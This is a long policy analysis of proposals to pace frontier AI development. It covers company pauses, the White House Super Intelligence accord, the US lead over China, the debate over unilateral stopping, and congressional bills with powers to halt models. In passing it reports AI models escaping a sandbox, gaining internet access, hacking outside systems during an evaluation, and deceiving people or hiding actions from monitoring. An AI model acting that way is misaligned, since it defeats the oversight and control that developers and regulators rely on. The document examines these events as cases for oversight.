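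Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are so close together. The delay is smaller relative to Anthropic's own acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts his appeals for restraint with METR's estimate that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubled its pace and then stopped entirely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks. Anthropic has not stopped entirely, since research on its existing models can continue.

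The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. Constantin adds that it will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and that it has delayed some launches. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff have moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

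OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

In the middle of that pause, on September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks for at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

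1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

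The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

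The signing did not settle whether further measures should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The kind of internal team the accord calls for can issue such warnings, but someone with authority has to act on them. The board committee is supposed to provide that authority, though its members still answer to the company's shareholders.

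Outsiders can check only a little of this:

| Voluntary step | What someone outside the company can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Almost nothing; an embedded evaluator could inspect the computing records |
| Anthropic's release pause | Whether a new model goes on general sale, but not whether the filters are the reason |
| Anthropic's staff moves | Perhaps a few senior people's new roles, but not what the others work on |
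| 18,000 security fixes | Nothing without internal records; the total also does not show how serious the flaws were |
| OpenAI's training pause | Almost nothing, as with Anthropic's delay |
| The accord's four layers | Whether a company names an auditor and a board committee, but not whether its controls work unless the auditor may publish |

Even an evaluator with the computing records would struggle to establish how long Anthropic delayed, because that depends on when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and companies often miss their own deadlines for ordinary reasons. A statute could help by requiring each company to register the planned start of a large training run with the federal AI center months ahead, so that the center could tell a real delay from a late announcement.

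### Whether China would catch up

A US law would not slow Chinese developers. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) points out that Amodei's September plan depended partly on the United States slowing down without letting China get ahead, and that this problem remains. Amodei himself opposes a full stop to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

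In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to afford reasonable precautions. He wants the government and the companies to do four things:

- **Control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment**, so that Chinese developers have less computing power for training.
- **Block remote access to data centers**, because a developer that cannot import a chip can otherwise rent one in another country.
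- **Protect model weights**, since a thief who copied them would erase the lead at once.
- **Act against distillation**, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so gets some of the benefit of its rival's research cheaply.

Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. The five principles would help protect model weights, because a company would need better security to pass a capability threshold.

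Whether the lead is large enough depends on how long a US law would delay US companies. Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project expects a 60- to 90-day waiting period to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers weren't delayed, a 12-month lead would shrink to 7 to 8.5 months, and a 6-month lead to 1 to 2.5 months. Larsen and Dean expect their 15% limit on capabilities research to cause a delay of about a year, which would eliminate even a 12-month lead.

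This is a serious problem for Amodei's hope, expressed in September, that pacing would gain one or two extra years without giving up the US lead. He estimates that the lead is a year at most in ordinary circumstances, so US rules could not provide that much time unless China slowed down as well. Export controls might slow China somewhat, and an agreement with China might do more. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit anyone's training.

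The assumption that Chinese developers would lose no time is too pessimistic, because those who rely on distillation would have fewer strong models to copy if US companies released them later. The size of the lead depends on which models are compared. Comparing only released models leaves out those that US companies keep for themselves, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so a pause in releases would make the lead look smaller even if it had not shrunk. The estimate of 6 to 12 months also comes from a chief executive who wants both a slower industry and tighter export controls.

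Some critics reject the idea that the lead is worth protecting. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has sympathy for Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he writes that he finds it hard to take seriously the practice of calling them "distillation attackers". His view is reasonable for someone who worries more about a few US companies controlling the technology than about its spread. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's thresholds, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its developer publishes the weights.

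### Who would gain from the rules

Critics on the left and right suspect that Amodei wants rules that would suit Anthropic. Karpf thinks his concern is genuine but says that every proposal in the September plan benefits the company, and that it would revise any that got in its way. Anthropic already does much of the testing that it wants the government to require of others. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

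The Patriot Post also asks who would benefit most, and why a government agency would be better at recognizing safe AI than the people who build it. It quotes Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Regulators have decades of experience with plane crashes and drug side effects but almost none with frontier models. This is a good argument against trusting the agency's technical judgment blindly, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to the companies, which have the same gaps in knowledge and lose money when they wait.

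The market's reaction added to the suspicion. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the essay appeared and finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45. Investors may have expected the rules to protect the company, or decided that a careful company was a safer investment. Nolan reports that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company has not confirmed. Some investors may also have been relieved to hear that no incident lay behind the delay. We cannot tell from one day's trading which explanation is right, or infer Amodei's motives from any of them.

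In the usual form of regulatory capture, a large company supports rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A law limited to frontier companies mostly avoids this problem, because a startup far from the frontier would have no duties under it. But the law could burden a startup that is about to reach the frontier. If testing and evaluators cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them, while a challenger with $1 billion would spend 10%. The challenger might stay just below the law's threshold or sell itself to a larger company. Congress could reduce this effect by charging fees in proportion to revenue, while still holding small developers to the same safety standard.

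The principles would also affect the leading companies differently. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would demand fewer changes from it than from its rivals. A waiting period would delay every frontier company and leave their order much the same, which favors whoever is ahead. A capability threshold would hurt the leader most, because it would reach the threshold first and, if its safeguards were inadequate, have to wait while the others caught up. The fifth principle would be an odd proposal if Amodei wanted only to protect Anthropic's position.

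Karpf's suspicion is more convincing about Anthropic's lobbying than about the essay, because the company's October draft bill was much weaker than the November principles. Anthropic has promised a revision, which will be better evidence of what the company is willing to accept than either essay is.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals, but not all his rivals reacted that way. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply to the September essay, which agrees on the need to pace the frontier. Support from several large companies could still reflect a shared interest in keeping newcomers out, so which companies the law would cover or exempt deserves more attention than whether its supporters are sincere.

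### Why not stop alone

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little, and that a company that believes its technology might kill everyone should stop building it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on RSI, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Häggström compares the company to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he revised the figure to 85.

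This position became known as SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in the debate that the blogger Scott Alexander began with his post *Against SURA*. It holds that companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that employees should resign and explain their fears to the press and to governments.

Alexander's preferred outcome is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second choice is a pause among the companies that care most about safety, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He also wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, which Vitalik summarizes. Under this plan, the safety-minded companies would race to build a lead, then stop together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They would use their lead to make one system as safe as possible and release it just before the others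 catch up.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives the economic argument for such a lead. Safety measures take time and money, and only a company that is some way ahead of its rivals can spare the time and money for them. If the leaders stopped now, the trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. The post is sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and a reader who thinks the danger is closer will find a long race for a lead much less attractive.

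Vitalik objects that anyone can use the same reasoning. He applies a test from Alexander's earlier writing, which asks people to act in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every company that considers itself the responsible one would have a reason to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that the burden of proof is on those who keep building. He also notes that the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

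Amodei rejects the reasoning behind Plan C, at least as a description of Anthropic. He writes that the "Race to the Top" means setting an example, not finishing a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one. But he admits that a leading company has more influence on the others and that its lead also speeds up the whole field. An outsider would struggle to tell the two strategies apart, because both require Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

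If one company stopped permanently, it would directly delay progress very little. If Anthropic's US rivals are a few months behind, they will reach its present level in that time. Any longer delay would depend on whether the decision persuaded other companies to stop or frightened governments into acting, and nobody knows how likely that is. A company as valuable as Anthropic would certainly get attention by giving up its main business. But it would also lose most of the revenue that pays for its safety research, and it could not stop again later to greater effect.

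*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a version that avoids much of this drawback. One company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If others do not follow, it resumes. Irving thinks Alexander's arguments fail against a pause like this.

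Anthropic's six-week delay has some of these features. The company chose the terms and moved staff to safety work, but capabilities research continues, and any extension depends on Anthropic's progress, not on what its rivals do. The delay therefore gives OpenAI and Google no particular reason to join in. A conditional pause would, because each company would know that refusing would restart the race.

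Irving himself points out the difficulty with such a pause. The company has to decide whether the others have really followed, but the evidence is ambiguous and depends on guesses about their strategy, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. OpenAI might say it had paused while moving the same work into a project with another name. If Anthropic wrongly believed OpenAI, it would fall behind, and if it doubted a genuine pause, it would restart the race needlessly. A law that put inspectors at every frontier company would spare Anthropic from making that judgment, because an official could compare each company's computing records with its promise.

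## The bills in Congress and the votes they need

No bill pending in Congress contains all five of Amodei's principles. ethanelasky, who listed the main bills in November, finds most of them more modest than pacing. The table compares five of them. The rows for the House bills are based on the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and the other two rows rely on press reports and a summary by the sponsors.

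| Bill | Principles it contains | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Parts of 1, 2 and 3: incident reports, outside assessors, emergency orders | Commerce Department | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and possible prison for defying an order |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Part of 2: testing and a power to block releases | Commerce Department | No text published by mid-September |
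| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Part of 1: reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities | Commerce Department | $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Parts of 1 and 2: incident reports and shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Stricter versions of 2 and 5: approval before release, a ban above a certain capability | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Roll Call gives no figure |

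### Which principles have a sponsor

Incident reporting has the widest support. Heron's developer probably wouldn't have to report the May break-in under California's and New York's laws, because the model injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report within 72 hours, because it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, interprets this as covering every escape from a sandbox, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

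The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report an incident. It would also cover near misses, such as an attempted theft of model weights that failed only through luck. Governments could not use a company's report to regulate the company or punish it for the incident, though they could act on a danger that the report revealed. The restriction should make companies more willing to report, but it could also stop officials from using good evidence of a recurring problem to write a rule against it.

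None of the three House bills requires a risk assessment when training starts. Under the FRONTIER Act, large companies would submit a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, much as they do under California law.

The FRONTIER Act also comes closest to requiring embedded evaluators. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor could see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems. It would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask it to soften a report before the government saw it. But the company would choose its assessor, and the assessor would not have to keep anyone on the premises.

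The standard these assessors apply is weaker than it looks. A company passes if its precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a substantial risk by pointing to large benefits. Amodei's thresholds instead depend on whether safety has kept up with capability.

Two other Senate bills concern testing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that the company would not need government approval or have to fix anything the agency found. A tougher bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million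 a day. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the program would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods or modify themselves to escape human control.

No member of Congress has sponsored the waiting period. The closest provision, in the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a company to report a model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could greatly speed up AI research. Companies generally do prompt their models to do this work, so the condition might exclude most of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. The company could also keep using the model as before once it had filed the report. The Commerce Department probably could not add a waiting period to the FRONTIER Act by regulation, because the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the department's rulemaking power under the bill as "narrow".

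A waiting period could borrow wording from the FRONTIER Act, under which an emergency order against one model would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A similar clause would stop a company from saving Heron's outputs during the wait and training a successor on them afterward.

No one in Congress has sponsored capability thresholds in the form Amodei wants. The FRONTIER Act lets each company set its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum rules from Commerce. At the other extreme, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, however good its safeguards. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release,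 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Their bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans. Amodei believes current models can already deceive people, so the ban might cover products now on sale. He would presumably oppose the ban, since he rejects a complete stop to AI development.

### Two powers to halt a model

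The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both let a cabinet secretary stop a model without going to a judge first.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Finding | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred |
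| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Running the model, or users' access to it; the listed measures do not mention training |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |

Suppose the commerce secretary halts Heron on May 20, 2027 with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. The company has until May 30 to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the company asks on the last day, the secretary has until June 29 to decide. A final order issued that day would last until September 27, so Heron would be idle for 130 days. The secretary could then renew the order, but only with a new finding based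 on the facts at the time.

For the first 40 of those days, no court could review the order, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Airlines get a much faster appeal, and 40 days is a long time to wait, especially because the secretary can skip advance notice in an emergency and choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

The secretary might not be able to halt Heron at all. A catastrophic risk under this bill involves harm on the same scale as in California's law, and faulty monitoring alone is weak evidence of such a risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill because the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

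The bill's wording is ambiguous, however. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A secretary could argue that such a risk is present today even if the disaster might be a year away. A judge might well reply that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress should decide which reading it wants before a company and the government fight over it in court.

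The AI Kill Switch Act is easier to trigger in one respect, because a covered incident need not hurt anyone. A model only has to hide its actions from monitoring or pursue a goal its developer did not intend. But officials must wait for an incident, so they could not act on a dangerous test result. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Heron escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so in both cases the company could argue that the exception applied. The government would have the better argument, since a third party's server is not part of a test, but a clearer definition would avoid the dispute.

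A company subject to a shutdown order can petition the secretary, who has five days to answer. If the secretary does not reply, the petition fails. The order also has no time limit, so it could outlast the danger simply because nobody reviewed it.

Neither bill matches Amodei's standard of an "unacceptable risk to the public", which would let officials act before an incident and without an imminent catastrophe. But the fines under both bills could exceed the extra $2 billion a year that Northgate earned by racing in the earlier example. Defying an order for a year would cost it up to $3.65 billion under the FRONTIER Act and up to $7.3 billion under the AI Kill Switch Act.

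The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to issue another order like June's export letter. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to restrict a model by citing a different reason.

### What happened to the bills in 2026

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but each would get a new number and start over in committee.

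The House bills have made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees in July and had gone no further by early September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists one sponsor for the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

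In September, Semafor described the Senate draft as the only AI safety bill with a real chance of passing before 2027. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block some releases. A company could challenge a block in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

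The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Anthropic also had objections, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl report. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and opposed giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and the dispute put a deal on hold. Amodei has since proposed that an agency be able to stop a training run. Anthropic may have objected to the details of the Senate's version rather than to any such power, but legislators have good reason to ask which position its lobbyists now hold.

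On September 29, the day the White House accord was signed, Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate bill that he and Senator Brian Schatz support, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. This route is faster, but any one senator can block it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

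### The votes needed in 2027

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November 3 midterms and take control in January. Parekh notes that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She is in line to replace Cruz as chair, which would give her much more control over which bills get a hearing.

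A majority can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. To override a presidential veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Democrats need at least 51 senators for control, because a Republican vice president breaks ties. If they had exactly 51 and all voted together, they would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto. In the House, a bare majority of 218 would need 72 Republicans to override a veto. A larger Democratic majority would need fewer Republicans, but would still need some after any likely midterm result.

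At the United Nations in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI development as a winner-take-all race. He might still sign a narrow bill, particularly if it limited state laws. The FRONTIER Act limits state laws in three areas and has Republican sponsors, so it is a more plausible starting point for Amodei's principles than a new bill written by Democrats alone.

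Supporters could also attach AI rules to a bill that both parties want to pass. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of the annual defense bill. The tactic is riskier in the last days of 2026. If Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to consider a bill are up, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him.

ethanelasky is more hopeful about the content of a bill than these numbers suggest. Few voters follow AI bills closely and the parties have not yet taken fixed positions, so a well-informed conversation with a congressional aide can still change the text. A major AI incident could also create support for something much stronger, in which case legislators would need a serious draft ready.

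### Reactions to the September essay

Altman agreed with Amodei's call in September to pace frontier AI development, while Karpf objected that the plan lacked penalties. Politicians were already arguing about related questions, and their statements below were not direct replies to Amodei.

Sanders said on September 23 that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is "irresponsible" to let them build more advanced products. Casar rejected voluntary commitments, arguing that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, cautiously welcomed their bill. Its chief executive praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which resembles the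 third step of Amodei's September plan.

### Reactions to Part 2

The November essay gave critics a more specific proposal to judge. In a National Review post the next day, Terry reported the chilly reception and described the essay as another attempt by Amodei to have the government impose his preferred rules on every frontier company. She notes that he promotes Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of those rules.

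OpenAI's response was warmer, but Altman and Brockman's essay left out government enforcement. A legislator looking for industry support could therefore quote both companies in favor of capability thresholds, but only Anthropic's chief executive in favor of making them law.

Parekh thinks the essay puts Amodei directly against the White House on state regulation. That could make the president less likely to sign even the parts of the outline that Republicans have already sponsored.
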